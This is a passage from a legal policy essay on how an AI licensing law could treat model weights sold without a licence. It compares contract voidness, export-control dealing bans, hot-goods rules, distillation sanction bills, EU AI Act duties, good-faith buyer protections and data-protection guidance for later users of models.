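A could reply that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though no human can easily read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is normally a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. A might also claim that the weights are a compilation of their training data, but A probably doesn't own most of that data, and the United States has no separate right in databases. Henderson and Lemley's view seems right for most models, though a court might be reluctant to hold that something so expensive to produce has no protection.

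English property law is no more helpful to A. It traditionally recognised physical things and rights enforceable in court, such as debts, as property. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 allows things that fit neither category to be property, but leaves judges to decide which ones qualify. The Law Commission, whose work led to the Act, thought that a digital thing should count as property only if one person's use of it prevents others from using it. A bitcoin would meet that test, but a weight file probably would not, because A and B can both run the same model at once.

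Trade secret law is probably the most useful protection for A, the company that broke the licensing rule. It can stop people from using or disclosing information they obtained improperly. But it depends on keeping the weights secret, so it becomes much weaker once they leak onto a public model hub. It also gives the right to sue to the company that broke the rule.

Voiding a contract for ordinary software can leave the customer without permission to use it, so that running it infringes copyright. If nobody has copyright in the weights, B may not need A's permission to run them, and cancelling that permission would achieve little. C's position is stronger still because it never had a contract with A. Even if copyright did apply, a rule that depended on it would leave A to enforce public safety law, and A might prefer to collect a fee rather than stop the use.

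Invalidity can also remove controls that the public would want to keep. A's contract probably forbids B to publish the weights and requires B to store them securely. If the whole contract is void, so are those promises. Under section 139 of the German Civil Code, one void part voids the entire transaction unless the parties would have made it without that part. A rule that only prevents A from enforcing the contract has the same problem, since A is the one who would enforce the security terms. Trade secret law might still stop B from publishing the weights, but a licensing statute shouldn't rely on that. It should provide that confidentiality and security terms survive, and let the regulator enforce them if A doesn't.

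### The rules applied to A, B and C

The table applies each rule to A's sale as if a legislature had copied it into an AI licensing statute. A knew it had no licence, but B and C did not know this. B needed no licence to supply the model to C. The last row applies if the statute contains no such rule.

| Rule | A's $40 million sale | B's $5 million licence to C | May C keep running the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
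| *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, section 13 | Void. B can seek a refund but must give up what it received; A can also rely on the invalidity | A separate contract, but C may claim that B had no rights to license | Probably; invalidity alone doesn't order C to stop |
| *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, sections 26–28 | B can recover the price and compensation, unless a court lets A keep the money | Stands, unless the statute also copies section 27 | Yes |
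| Securities Exchange Act, section 29(b) | B can cancel and recover the price, less the value it received; A can't enforce the sale | Stands | Yes |
| German Civil Code, section 134 | Void only if the statute's purpose requires it; B can then seek restitution | A court would assess it separately | Yes, unless the statute also forbids use |
| No clause; *Patel v Mirza* | B can probably recover the price if it accounts for its benefits | Probably stands | Yes |

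The last column hardly changes because all these rules allocate rights and money between the parties. They can affect C's contract with B, but C can still run the file without anyone's help. Stopping C requires a ban on using the model or an order against C.

### The case for voidness

Making the transfer void can take away A's profit without a prosecutor. Having to refund $40 million would hurt A far more than the Risk Evaluation Act's minimum fine, which could be as little as $1 million. B's lawyers could bring the claim even if the regulator didn't know about the sale. A refund also matches the price automatically, so the legislature doesn't have to guess the right amount in advance, as it does with a fine.

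A rule that makes a transfer void can affect a deal long before anyone sues. A bank won't lend much against a model if the borrower's contract for it may be void, and insurers, auditors and any company thinking of buying B would want to see A's licence. Serious commercial buyers would then have a strong reason to check, provided that the government published a register of licences. Regulators could never hire enough inspectors to check as much themselves.

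The main weakness is that the people entitled to sue often don't want to. If the model turns out to be worth $100 million to B, B would lose out by reclaiming $40 million and having to stop using it. B would gain from a refund if the model were worth only $10 million. Buyers would therefore tend to sue over disappointing models and keep quiet about powerful ones, while a regulator would usually want the reverse. Letting B keep a copy after a refund would give B a reason to sue, but it would mean paying B to keep an illegal model.

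B might also struggle to collect the money. A might have spent the $40 million on computing by the time B sued, or sold the weights through a company with no other assets. Voidness works better against payments that are still due. If B had agreed to pay in eight annual instalments of $5 million, it could stop paying after learning of the breach. Sellers who expected trouble would insist on payment in advance, and buyers who understood the risk would demand a lower price.

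Making contracts void also gives the parties a way out of bargains they regret. The price of AI services tends to fall quickly. If a rival offered C an equally good model for $1 million a year, C could save $4 million a year by showing that its contract was void. A rule that voids the sale for everyone could even help A. If another buyer offered $100 million for exclusive rights, A might claim that its own breach had made the first sale void, return B's $40 million and come out $60 million ahead. B would lose its claim to updates and any promise from A to cover its costs if it were sued over the training data.

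Courts can sometimes prevent this. In a German case reproduced by the University of Trier, a builder and a customer had agreed to do without an invoice, and the builder then relied on the illegality to avoid responsibility for defective work. The Federal Court of Justice held in 2008 that good faith prevented him from doing so. To the objection that parties can't use good faith to get around a statutory prohibition, it answered that only the agreement about the invoice had broken the law. From 2013 onwards, after the legislature had tightened the law on undeclared work, the court refused to help customers who had knowingly joined in hiding the work. A buyer that knew A had no licence would therefore probably get little help from a court, but those decisions don't count against a buyer that didn't know.

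For sales of weights, the Financial Services and Markets Act's approach seems the best of the four. It denies A the price, stops A from exploiting its own breach, and leaves B's useful rights intact. An AI version should make any refund conditional on B deleting every copy and modified version it controls, with a senior officer of B personally liable for any false declaration that this has been done. If B knew that A had no licence, the money should go to the public treasury. Otherwise, B could buy illegal models knowing that it would get a refund for any that disappointed.

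## Forbidding later holders to deal with the model

A dealing ban can stop C from running the model and E from sharing its download, even if B is unwilling to sue. A refund can take away A's profit, but it doesn't stop C or E.

Some statutory bans apply to a tainted item and bind anyone who handles it. Others apply to a person, or to the supply of a product in a particular market. Most predate the trade in model weights and fit it imperfectly.

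### Bans that attach to the item

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US rules on exporting civilian goods, software and technology. General Prohibition Ten, in *Part 736* of the EAR, forbids people to sell, buy, finance, store, use, lend, dispose of, transport or service an item if they know somebody has violated the regulations in connection with it, or is about to.

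The government has to prove that the regulations cover the item, that somebody violated them (or meant to) in connection with it, and that the defendant knew this when dealing with the item. The defendant need not have committed the original violation. Suppose A sent the weights to B, a foreign company, without an export licence that the regulations required. If B tells C how it got the model, C violates the prohibition by running B's fine-tuned version, provided that it still counts as the same item. The prohibition covers dealings with an item "in whole or in part", which helps the government, but unlike the FRONTIER Act, it has no rule on descendants.

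Knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a court can infer that awareness from a deliberate refusal to look. BIS advises companies to watch for "red flags", meaning abnormal circumstances suggesting that an item is going to the wrong user, use or place. It would surely be a red flag if a seller offered a frontier model at a tenth of its usual price and wouldn't explain where it came from.

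BIS's *Part 764*, on enforcement, contains a nearly identical ban that also covers negotiating such a deal. A wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The ban also applies to foreigners outside the United States, although American officials may find it hard to punish them. The underlying statute, *50 U.S.C. § 4819 Penalties*, exempts only people who obtain "valid authorization".

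The ban is so broad that once C learns of the violation, it may neither store the file nor dispose of it. To do either lawfully, C must notify the director of export enforcement and get permission from BIS. Later dealings within that permission are lawful, but C remains liable for earlier ones and may need a separate licence to send the model elsewhere. A person who returns an illegally exported item to the United States only has to notify the director. That rule works for a machine tool but not for model weights. An AI statute should instead let holders delete the model without permission, once they have told the regulator who supplied it and who received copies.

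Dealing with an item can also remain illegal after the government abolishes the rule that was broken. The United States ended its comprehensive embargo on Libya in April 2004, but the ban still applied to equipment that companies had illegally shipped there before then. Anyone who knowingly repaired that equipment would have broken the law, so BIS had to write an exemption. For less sensitive equipment, a company need only report how the item reached Libya, within 90 days of first dealing with it. More sensitive equipment needs a licence, and the exemption excludes anyone who took part in the original illegal export. A licensing regime for AI will need a similar clause whenever it raises a computing threshold. Otherwise, old models could remain illegal while equally powerful new ones are lawful.

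American officials already have a small version of this problem with model weights. A rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models anywhere in the world. According to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule but left the text in place. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the department removed the control on weights on 19 November 2026. A company that exported such weights without a licence between those dates may technically have committed a violation, and removing the control doesn't obviously cure it. Prosecution seems very unlikely after Commerce's announcement, but a cautious buyer's lawyers might still ask about such exports.

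Exporting advanced weights no longer violates the regulations just because the model is powerful. General Prohibition Ten still applies if there is another violation, such as sending the weights to an embargoed country or ignoring a letter like the one that forced Anthropic's models offline in June. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* notes that the department's letter treated an AI model as a controlled item and access to it as an export, and calls both claims novel. If courts accept them, D might violate the prohibition by using hosted access that it knew C was exporting illegally.

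But if A's only breach was to train the model without a domestic licence, A has not violated the export regulations and General Prohibition Ten doesn't apply. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) thought the export regulations were among the more promising existing powers over AI, but concluded that existing powers could not together provide a full licensing regime. A legislature would therefore have to copy the prohibition into its licensing statute.

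The ban should not copy the EAR's exclusion for published software. Under section 734.7 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), unclassified software and technology fall outside the EAR once they are available to the public "without restrictions upon" their further dissemination, for instance on a public website. The section doesn't expressly require the person who posts a file to have any right to do so. E could argue that the leak to the model hub put A's weights outside the regulations and ended the ban for everybody. The government could reply that a stolen file is not free of restrictions, because A never gave up its rights. E's argument is at least plausible, and if it succeeded, a public leak, the most damaging sort of breach, would release the model from the ban.

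The same section has an exception that would suit AI better. Files for making certain firearms remain subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online, if they are ready for use in a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool. Weight files are just as ready to use, so a licensing statute could provide that publication never lifts a restriction on weights, without applying that rule to research papers about the model.

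### Bans that don't require knowledge

General Prohibition Ten is hard to enforce against people who can plausibly say they didn't know about the violation. The American Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 avoids this difficulty. Section 15(a)(1) forbids any person to ship or sell across state lines what lawyers call "hot goods", which are goods made by workers whose employer broke the rules on minimum wages or overtime.

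In *Citicorp Industrial Credit, Inc. v. Brock* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the ban to a lender. Citicorp had lent money to a clothing manufacturer, Ely, and taken a security interest in its inventory. By February 1985 Ely owed more than $9.5 million and was failing. Its employees worked without pay from 27 January to 19 February, when Citicorp took possession of the finished clothes. The Labor Department obtained court orders against shipping the clothes that the unpaid employees had made.

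The Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the ban covered Citicorp, rejecting its argument that Congress had meant to bind only guilty parties. The Act's ban applies to "any person" and exempts only common carriers and good-faith buyers who hold a written assurance from the producer. Citicorp was neither, and the Court saw no reason to treat a lender better than those buyers. The Court also thought the ban was meant to do more than punish employers. Underpaid labour makes goods cheaper, and the Act was meant to keep those goods from competing with goods made by lawfully paid workers, whoever owned them. Lenders that might be left with unsaleable stock would have a reason to insist that borrowers pay their workers.

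Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the dissenters in *Citicorp Industrial Credit, Inc. v. Brock*, objected that nothing in the Act's language or history suggested that Congress had in mind a failing employer that can't pay for the last days of work. He may well be right about the history. Citicorp was also not entirely innocent, since a lower court found that it knew Ely could not pay its workers once the loan stopped. But the majority's reasoning is more useful for AI, because a dangerous model is no safer when a bank has acquired it honestly.

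The ban also proved effective at extracting money. While the appeal was pending, the courts let Citicorp sell the clothes on condition that it set aside some of the proceeds, eventually $1.5 million, to pay the workers if it lost. According to a later U.S. Department of Justice brief, an appeals court relied on *Citicorp* to revive a hot-goods case after a bankruptcy court had ordered the proceeds to go to the trustee. The bankruptcy point could matter a great deal for AI. If A went bankrupt, its weights might be its most valuable asset, and the trustee would want to sell them to the highest bidder, but a hot-goods rule would bar the trustee from selling them across state lines.

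The hot-goods wording would still need changes, because it covers shipping and selling but not use. Underpriced clothes harm competitors when somebody sells them, no matter who wears them afterwards. With a restricted model, use may be the most dangerous part. B could run the model in its own data centre for ten years and still comply with a hot-goods rule, as long as it never resold the model.

The two American rules would work better together. A regulator should be able to get a court order against anyone who has a restricted model, whatever that person knew, because an order to stop isn't a punishment. Fines and prison should require knowledge or prior notice. This would let the regulator act against B and C as soon as it discovers the breach, without punishing either for what it did before it knew or was notified.

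### Bans that attach to the person

Two bills in Congress would punish foreigners who extract capabilities from American AI models, usually by distillation. The stricter one is S. 5252, the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act. Senator Bill Hagerty, a Republican, introduced it on 5 August with one Republican and two Democratic colleagues, according to his office's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026). The other is H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. IAPS, a think tank that supports stronger action, reports in its memo *AI Distillation Attacks* that the bill's House committee approved it 43 to 0 in April.

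Both bills rely on the Entity List, which names organisations that Americans generally may not supply without a licence from BIS. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* describes a recent addition to the list, for which officials will refuse licences by default. The bills also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions, to freeze a person's assets and forbid transactions in them.

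| | H.R. 8283 | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 15 April 2026 | 5 August 2026 |
| Public list of attackers | Yes | Yes |
| Entity List | A committee of officials votes on each addition | Commerce must add everyone it identifies |
| Asset blocking | The President may order it | The President must order it |
| Room for bargaining | Wide | A waiver, after the President certifies to Congress that it is in the national interest |

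Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an article in favour of sanctions, argues that discretion is useful because the Chinese companies have something to bargain for if the President can delay a penalty or drop it in return for better behaviour. But the President may also use that discretion to do nothing. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that a panel of officials approved adding the Chinese developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The BLADE Act would make it harder for an administration to do this quietly.

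The BLADE Act defines the offence too loosely for a mandatory penalty. An extraction counts as an attack if it gets around access controls, uses fraudulent credentials, or merely violates a model owner's terms of service that specifically forbid using outputs to train other models. The definition sets no minimum number of questions, and scale matters only as evidence of intent. On a literal reading, a doctoral student in Brazil who trains a small model on 500 answers is an attacker, and Commerce would have to add the student to the Entity List once it had identified them.

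Maldonado makes this objection to the House bill in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*. Terms of service are private contracts that vary between companies and change often, and they forbid many things that pose little security risk. She would require intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction. The objection is even stronger against the BLADE Act, because its penalties are mandatory. A company could widen the reach of federal sanctions by editing its terms of service, and it would have a commercial reason to do so if it wanted to stop foreign competitors.

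Maldonado also worries about evidence, since the government would probably rely on disclosures from AI companies, as much of the public argument already does. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that in September Anthropic attributed nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with its Claude models to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot had said in July that its Kimi K3 model's gains came from changes to the architecture. Both claims could be partly right, as a developer can improve its architecture and also copy a rival's answers. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed, so Maldonado's proposal that the government publish a summary of its evidence for each name on the list seems a reasonable minimum.

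The BLADE Act defines a model's owner as any American person with enough intellectual property or contractual rights to control access, so the government doesn't have to prove that anyone owns the weights. But the bill has no exception for a model that its developer built illegally. If a foreign company distilled a model that its developer had trained without the required license, the government would still have to punish that company for copying it.

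### Whether the bills reach an American host

Suppose Commerce finds that a Chinese developer trained an open model partly on Claude's answers, and an American company hosts the weights and sells access to them. Adding the developer to the Entity List would not stop the host, because the list restricts what people may supply to the developer and the host has only downloaded the developer's file. The host would need a licence if it also sent the developer chips or unpublished software.

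Asset blocking covers any property in the United States in which the blocked person has an interest, so a host that paid the developer a share of its revenue would have to stop. Just Security expects blocking sanctions to affect payments, hosting arrangements and licensing relationships, and thinks they would raise hard questions for American companies whose products use Chinese open weights under permissive licences. A host of open weights can argue that the developer gave the file away and has no interest left in it. The government could point to the developer's copyright, but if Henderson and Lemley are right that copyright doesn't protect weights, the developer may not have one. However, Treasury officials interpret "interest" very broadly, and few companies would want to be the first to test the argument.

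The host would have a second defence. The emergency powers statute doesn't let the President regulate imports or exports of "information or informational materials" in any format, such as films, photographs and publications. In 2020 two federal courts relied partly on this exemption when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. The Treasury's rules generally limit the exemption to material that is complete when the transaction takes place, which a finished weight file would be. The developer could not rely on it to sell custom fine-tuning.

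The government's best reply is that people read a book or watch a film, whereas a model does work for them, like other software. A court could rule either way. A weight file consists entirely of numbers, which makes it seem like information, but a file that runs a power station also consists entirely of numbers. The BLADE Act doesn't resolve the question, because it directs the President to act under the emergency statute and leaves the exemption in place. As drafted, neither bill would clearly stop an American company from hosting weights it had downloaded for free, and the BLADE Act probably wouldn't.

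Punishing only the company that extracted a model's capabilities leaves a large gap, because the penalty doesn't affect later models built on the result. According to the National Law Review, in mid-2026 Chinese models processed about 61% of the text on OpenRouter, a service that directs customers' requests to different models. Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis of about 40% of new modified models on the hub Hugging Face. Just Security cites research suggesting that other Chinese developers also pick up extracted capabilities through open weights and published techniques. Even the federal government could go on using such later models, so IAPS wants H.R. 8283 to forbid agencies to use models from the companies the bill identifies.

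No federal rule appears to forbid private American companies to host such models, and Congress may well not pass either bill this year. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reports that leaders have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, but those bills cover chips and chipmaking machines. The distillation bills will lapse with this Congress if they aren't included in the defence bill or another law by early January. To cover American hosts, a new version would have to name the models, forbid hosting them and state that the exemption for informational materials doesn't apply. It would then ban the models themselves, and its drafters could expect a First Amendment challenge.

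### Bans on supplying a market

The EU AI Act regulates which AI systems companies may supply in Europe, wherever the systems were built. An importer of a high-risk AI system must check that the developer has completed the required assessment and paperwork, and must not supply the system if it has reason to think the system doesn't comply. A distributor has similar duties and may have to withdraw or recall systems it has already supplied. These duties have not yet taken effect. They cover finished systems, not the models inside them, so a hub that offers only a model's weights has no such duty to check them.

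The main power over general-purpose models belongs to the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to require a provider to restrict a model's supply, withdraw the model from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not appear to have ordered any model off the market so far.

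The power would work against a chatbot that A ran on its own servers, since A could switch it off. It is much weaker once the weights have left A's control. The Commission can order only a provider to recall a model, and B isn't one, because its fine-tuning used far less than a third of the computing A used. A would have to ask B and C to stop using the model, and they could refuse. National authorities have a separate power over finished systems that present a risk, and can give orders to importers, distributors and professional users. They could act against D's hospital software, but the Act probably wouldn't apply at all to a private person like E, who runs the file at home for fun.

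An importer needs to know which models it may not import, which is difficult when the breach happened abroad. Under a similar rule in British copyright law, a person infringes copyright by importing an article into the UK, or by possessing it in the course of a business, if they know or have reason to believe that it is an "infringing copy". An imported article made abroad can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

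In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the picture agency Getty tried to use this rule against Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that any had taken place in the UK. It argued that the model was an infringing copy because the developer had copied Getty's photographs to train it. The High Court accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so the rule can apply to a file of weights. But it held that a copy must contain the work, or have contained it at some time, and that the weights had never stored Getty's photographs. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point, so her reading may be overturned.

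The ruling doesn't apply directly to licensing breaches, but it is a useful warning to drafters. Getty lost because the law defined the forbidden article by what it contained, whereas Getty's complaint was about how the developer had made it. A licensing breach is also about how somebody made or obtained a model, and the weights don't show whether A had a licence. A statute that banned imports of "unlawful copies" could therefore fail in the same way. The statute should instead ban imports of any model whose training would have needed a licence if done in the country, unless the regulator has approved the model.

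Without a rule covering models trained abroad, a developer could avoid the licensing regime by renting a data centre in another country and sending the finished weights home. Medicines regulators solve the same problem by requiring approval before a product enters the market, wherever it is made. The objection to such a rule is that it would treat a foreign developer as a lawbreaker for training that was legal where it happened. Foreign developers may also complain about the cost, but they can't reasonably expect easier terms than domestic ones.

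### Bans on possession

A possession offence is the harshest form of dealing ban, because a person can commit it just by keeping the model. The UK government proposed one for AI tools in its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. The offence covers possessing, making, adapting or supplying a tool made or adapted for generating child sexual abuse images, and carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

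Prosecutors don't have to show that the defendant produced any images, which is a big advantage because a person who runs a model on a home computer may leave little evidence of what they did with it. The offence also covers everybody in a chain of supply, including a person in E's position who downloaded the file from a stranger. Because of the words "made or adapted for", it doesn't cover an ordinary image generator that somebody could misuse, but it does cover a version that a hobbyist has fine-tuned for the purpose.

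The same approach would be much harder to justify for most restricted models. The owner of a tool for making abuse images will nearly always know what it is for. But a model that A trained without a licence may look and behave just like a lawful one, so E could have it on a hard drive for years with no reason to suspect anything. Some restricted models will also be fairly harmless, for example where A would have got a licence if it had applied.

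A legislature could sensibly limit a possession offence to models that the regulator has tested and found capable of mass harm, such as by giving a beginner real help with a biological weapon. The offence should start only after the regulator has published the model's name and a way of identifying the file, and holders should get a few weeks to delete it or hand it in. Approved laboratories would need an exemption to study the model and build defences against it. For other restricted models, the ban on selling, hosting and using them is enough. Some unused copies would remain on old hard drives, but the police would be unlikely to find most of those even if possession were an offence.

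## Treating holders who acquired the model in good faith

If a ban on use starts with notice, B and C are not punished for what they did before they knew about A's breach, but they still lose the model. B has paid $40 million for weights it can no longer run, C has customers to serve, and D's hospitals rely on software that stops working when C's servers shut down. A legislature has to decide whether to treat honest holders better than dishonest ones, for example by letting them keep using the model, giving them time to stop, or compensating them.

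### Deciding who acted in good faith

A good-faith holder neither knew of the breach nor should have discovered it by reasonable checks. A court would start with what B's staff knew on the day they bought the weights. If the manager who negotiated the deal had heard that A never applied for a licence, B knew. If only a junior engineer in another department had heard it, whether B knew is less clear, and a statute should specify whose knowledge counts. It could sensibly count the knowledge of the people who negotiated, approved or tested the purchase.

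If B knew nothing, the court would ask what checks a reasonable buyer would have made. A company spending $40 million can look up the licence in a public register and find out how much computing the training took. D pays only for access, so it could reasonably ask C for just the model's name and licence number. E downloaded a free file and can't be expected to do much more than read the warnings on the page. Red flags of the kind that matter under export law should raise the standard for everyone.

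Skipping a check should normally count against a buyer only if the check would have revealed the breach. Suppose the seller got its licence by faking test results. The register would have shown a valid licence, so the buyer would not have discovered the breach by checking it. A legislature might still reserve its most generous treatment for buyers that checked, because a court can verify whether a buyer checked more easily than it can guess what a check would have found.

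Good faith can also end after the purchase. *The Trade Secrets Directive* (Nachtrab, 2019) explains that European law makes it unlawful to acquire, use or disclose a trade secret if the person knew, or ought to have known, at that time that it came from somebody who was using or disclosing it unlawfully. A company could therefore buy a secret honestly in January, learn the truth in May and break the law by using it in June. This rule suits AI models well because B keeps using the weights after it buys them.

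A letter from the regulator that names the model clearly counts as notice, but it is harder to say whether a newspaper story or a competitor's accusation does. If any accusation ended good faith, C's rivals could shut down its service by writing to its customers, but if only an official letter counted, C could ignore convincing evidence for months. C should have to ask the regulator within a few days of receiving a specific and credible accusation, and should be allowed to keep running its service until it gets an answer.

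*The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require "actual notice" for outsiders, which protects people who can't be expected to read government announcements but also helps companies that deliberately avoid finding out. A licensing regime should treat publication in an official register as notice to any company that sells models or hosts them commercially. Everyone else should get actual notice, and each seller should have to pass a notice on to its customers within a day or two.

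### How other laws protect honest buyers

A seller normally can't pass on better title than they have, so an honest buyer of a stolen car usually has to give it back. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted for sales of goods, makes exceptions in section 2-403. In the version published by the Iowa Legislature, a seller with voidable title can pass good title to a good-faith purchaser for value, even if the seller obtained the goods by criminal fraud or paid with a cheque that bounced. An owner who leaves goods with a merchant who deals in goods of that kind also risks losing them if the merchant sells them to an honest customer.

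The section probably doesn't apply to a downloaded file, because it covers goods. If it did apply to weights, its results would have little to do with safety. Suppose a foreign company lied to A about its identity, bought the weights and resold them to an honest firm. The honest firm would own its copy. If an employee of A had instead stolen the same file and sold it to that firm, the firm would own nothing, although the model would be equally dangerous.

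The same section also gives every buyer whatever title its seller had. Once an honest firm owns a car, it can generally pass ownership to a buyer who knows about the earlier fraud. Otherwise the firm would struggle to resell its own property. Applied to model weights, this rule would make laundering easy. An honest purchase of a car clears the title to that car only, but weights can be copied. A dishonest developer would need to find just one honest buyer, who could then sell any number of copies with good title.

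A's problem is that it lacked the government's permission, which good title doesn't supply. A pharmacist who buys an unapproved medicine in good faith may well own the pills but still can't sell them to patients. Good-faith purchase rules can help a court decide which of two companies should bear a loss, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether anybody may run the model.

Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, a court may let someone pay compensation instead of ordering them to stop using a secret, if they neither knew nor should have known of its unlawful source when they used it. The court must also find that an order to stop would cause them disproportionate harm and that compensation is a reasonably satisfactory remedy for the owner. The payment can't exceed the fees they would have owed for permission to use the secret for the period when the owner could have stopped them.

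The directive has a similar rule for products that benefit significantly from a stolen secret. According to the text on EU Monitor, making, selling, importing or storing such products is unlawful only if the person knew, or ought to have known, that somebody had used the secret unlawfully. D's hospital software might count as such a product if C's model came from stolen weights, but D would not be acting unlawfully until it had reason to suspect a theft.

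An AI licensing statute could not simply copy the compensation rule, because if A trained the model illegally, paying A for continued use would reward the company that broke the law. Paying A makes sense only where A is the victim, as when someone leaks the weights of a properly licensed model. The directive's preamble also rules out continued use that would break another law or be likely to harm consumers. The EU's legislators evidently accepted payment as a way to settle a private dispute about a secret, but not as grounds for an exemption from public rules.

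The American hot-goods rule on underpaid labour is closer to a licensing regime because it enforces a public law. It exempts honest buyers only if they paid for the goods without notice of a violation and relied on the producer's written assurance that the workers had received lawful wages. The exemption refers to goods that "were produced" lawfully, so a producer's general promise to obey the law in future is weak protection.

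A written assurance costs almost nothing and creates evidence. If A signs a false one, B can sue A for misrepresentation, and a statute can make the false statement a crime. C's assurance should come from A, since B may not know how A trained the model. The hot-goods exemption also lets the buyer resell the goods, which would be a mistake for AI because a lying developer could issue assurances to a hundred honest customers, who could all then sell copies. The assurance should protect B from fines and strengthen its claim to a refund or extra time, but it should not authorise B to pass on the weights.

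### What a later user of an unlawfully trained model must check

The nearest official guidance on AI comes from privacy law. In September 2024, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, what happens to a model if its developer trained it by processing personal data unlawfully. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted on 17 December, addresses that question and considers the position of later users. It applies the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which puts most duties on the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data.

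If the developer itself later uses the model while it still contains personal data, regulators should decide case by case whether the original breach makes that use unlawful. An order to delete the data would normally prevent the developer from using it again. If the developer justifies its later use by claiming a "legitimate interest", which means weighing its reasons against the rights of the people in the data, the regulator should take the original breach into account. Those people may never have expected such a use.

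Another company that deploys the model, as C does, must be able to show that its own processing is lawful. Regulators should consider whether it made an "appropriate assessment" of whether the developer had processed the personal data unlawfully. The assessment should cover where the data came from, including whether it came from a security breach, and whether a regulator or court has already found an infringement. The EDPB expects a more detailed assessment where the deployment creates greater risks for the people whose data went into the model. A company using a model to sort its own invoices could therefore do less than one offering a public chatbot that might reveal somebody's address.

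Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must sign a declaration that includes a statement of compliance with EU privacy law. According to the EDPB, regulators may take this declaration into account, but it isn't conclusive. This is stricter than the hot-goods rule, under which a written assurance can be a full defence. The stricter approach seems better for AI, because a developer that has broken the law has a strong incentive to sign anyway.

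C can also reduce the risk through how it deploys the model. When regulators weigh C's interests against those of the people whose data was used, they should consider how serious the original breach was and whether the developer built in technical protections, such as filters or access limits, that C can't get around. Under the opinion, these measures may not be enough.

In the third situation, the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it. The GDPR doesn't apply to the operation of an anonymous model, so the original breach should not affect later use. To count as anonymous, the model must pose only an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, whether directly or by asking the model questions. The regulator has to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, and can't accept a claim of anonymity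 on its own.

Regulators can still act against the original breach in all these situations. They may fine the developer, temporarily limit its processing or order it to delete part of the training data. If that isn't possible, they may order it to delete the whole dataset or the model, if this is proportionate. They can consider the danger to individuals, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data and what is technically and financially feasible, and may accept retraining instead. National law can be stricter, and the EDPB mentions an Italian rule that forbids the use of data processed in breach of privacy law.

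The opinion defines C's duty cautiously, saying that regulators should take into account whether C made an assessment but not describing a fixed procedure. In slides for a webinar the following April, the EDPB (2025) more firmly told companies deploying a model to check that it was not developed unlawfully. Mondaq's *Data protection and training AI models* warns that a company may be unable to meet its own GDPR duties if its model was developed unlawfully, even when it got the model from an outside supplier.

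The EDPB did not decide what happens to a company that makes a careful assessment and turns out to be wrong. The assessment is evidence that the company took its duties seriously, but a company in C's position could do everything the EDPB asks and still lose the model a year later. A licensing statute should settle this in advance, because buyers will check less if checking makes no difference to the outcome.

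Two ideas in the opinion would transfer well to licensing: a later user has its own duty, which grows with the risk, and it can't ignore an official finding of a breach. The rule on anonymous models needs more adaptation. Removing personal data from a model removes the reason privacy law restricted it, but a model trained without a safety licence is still unlicensed and may be just as dangerous. The equivalent for licensing would be to show, through the regulator's own tests, that the model no longer has the abilities that made a licence necessary.

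### How much a buyer can find out

Reasonable checks depend on reliable records. No general AI licensing register exists yet, so the best evidence comes from private licences on Hugging Face, the largest model hub. The studies below show how far a buyer could rely on the labels there, but not how many models breach public rules.

In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced datasets on Hugging Face to models trained on them, and then to applications on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They linked models to datasets using the models' descriptions, and found applications by searching for code that loads a model. This produced 294,012 possible chains of dataset, model and application. They had 232,270 left after removing chains where no application used the model directly and chains with a licence label they could not classify.

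In 91,067 of these, or about 39%, material with no clear licence went into something that carried a definite licence label further down the chain. For example, 1,656 applications use a popular text-search model labelled Apache-2.0, a licence that allows almost any use. Nine of the 21 training datasets listed in the model's description have no declared licence. A programmer who read only the label would probably never suspect that.

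Restrictions tend to disappear as well. Labels that allow nearly everything survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, compared with less than 7% for each type of label with significant restrictions. StarCoder, a model for writing code, came with a licence that forbids certain uses, but of the 321 applications that use it and have a recognisable licence, 314 no longer have that kind of label. The conditions of a public licence could get lost in the same way if regulators relied on each developer to copy them onto the next model's page.

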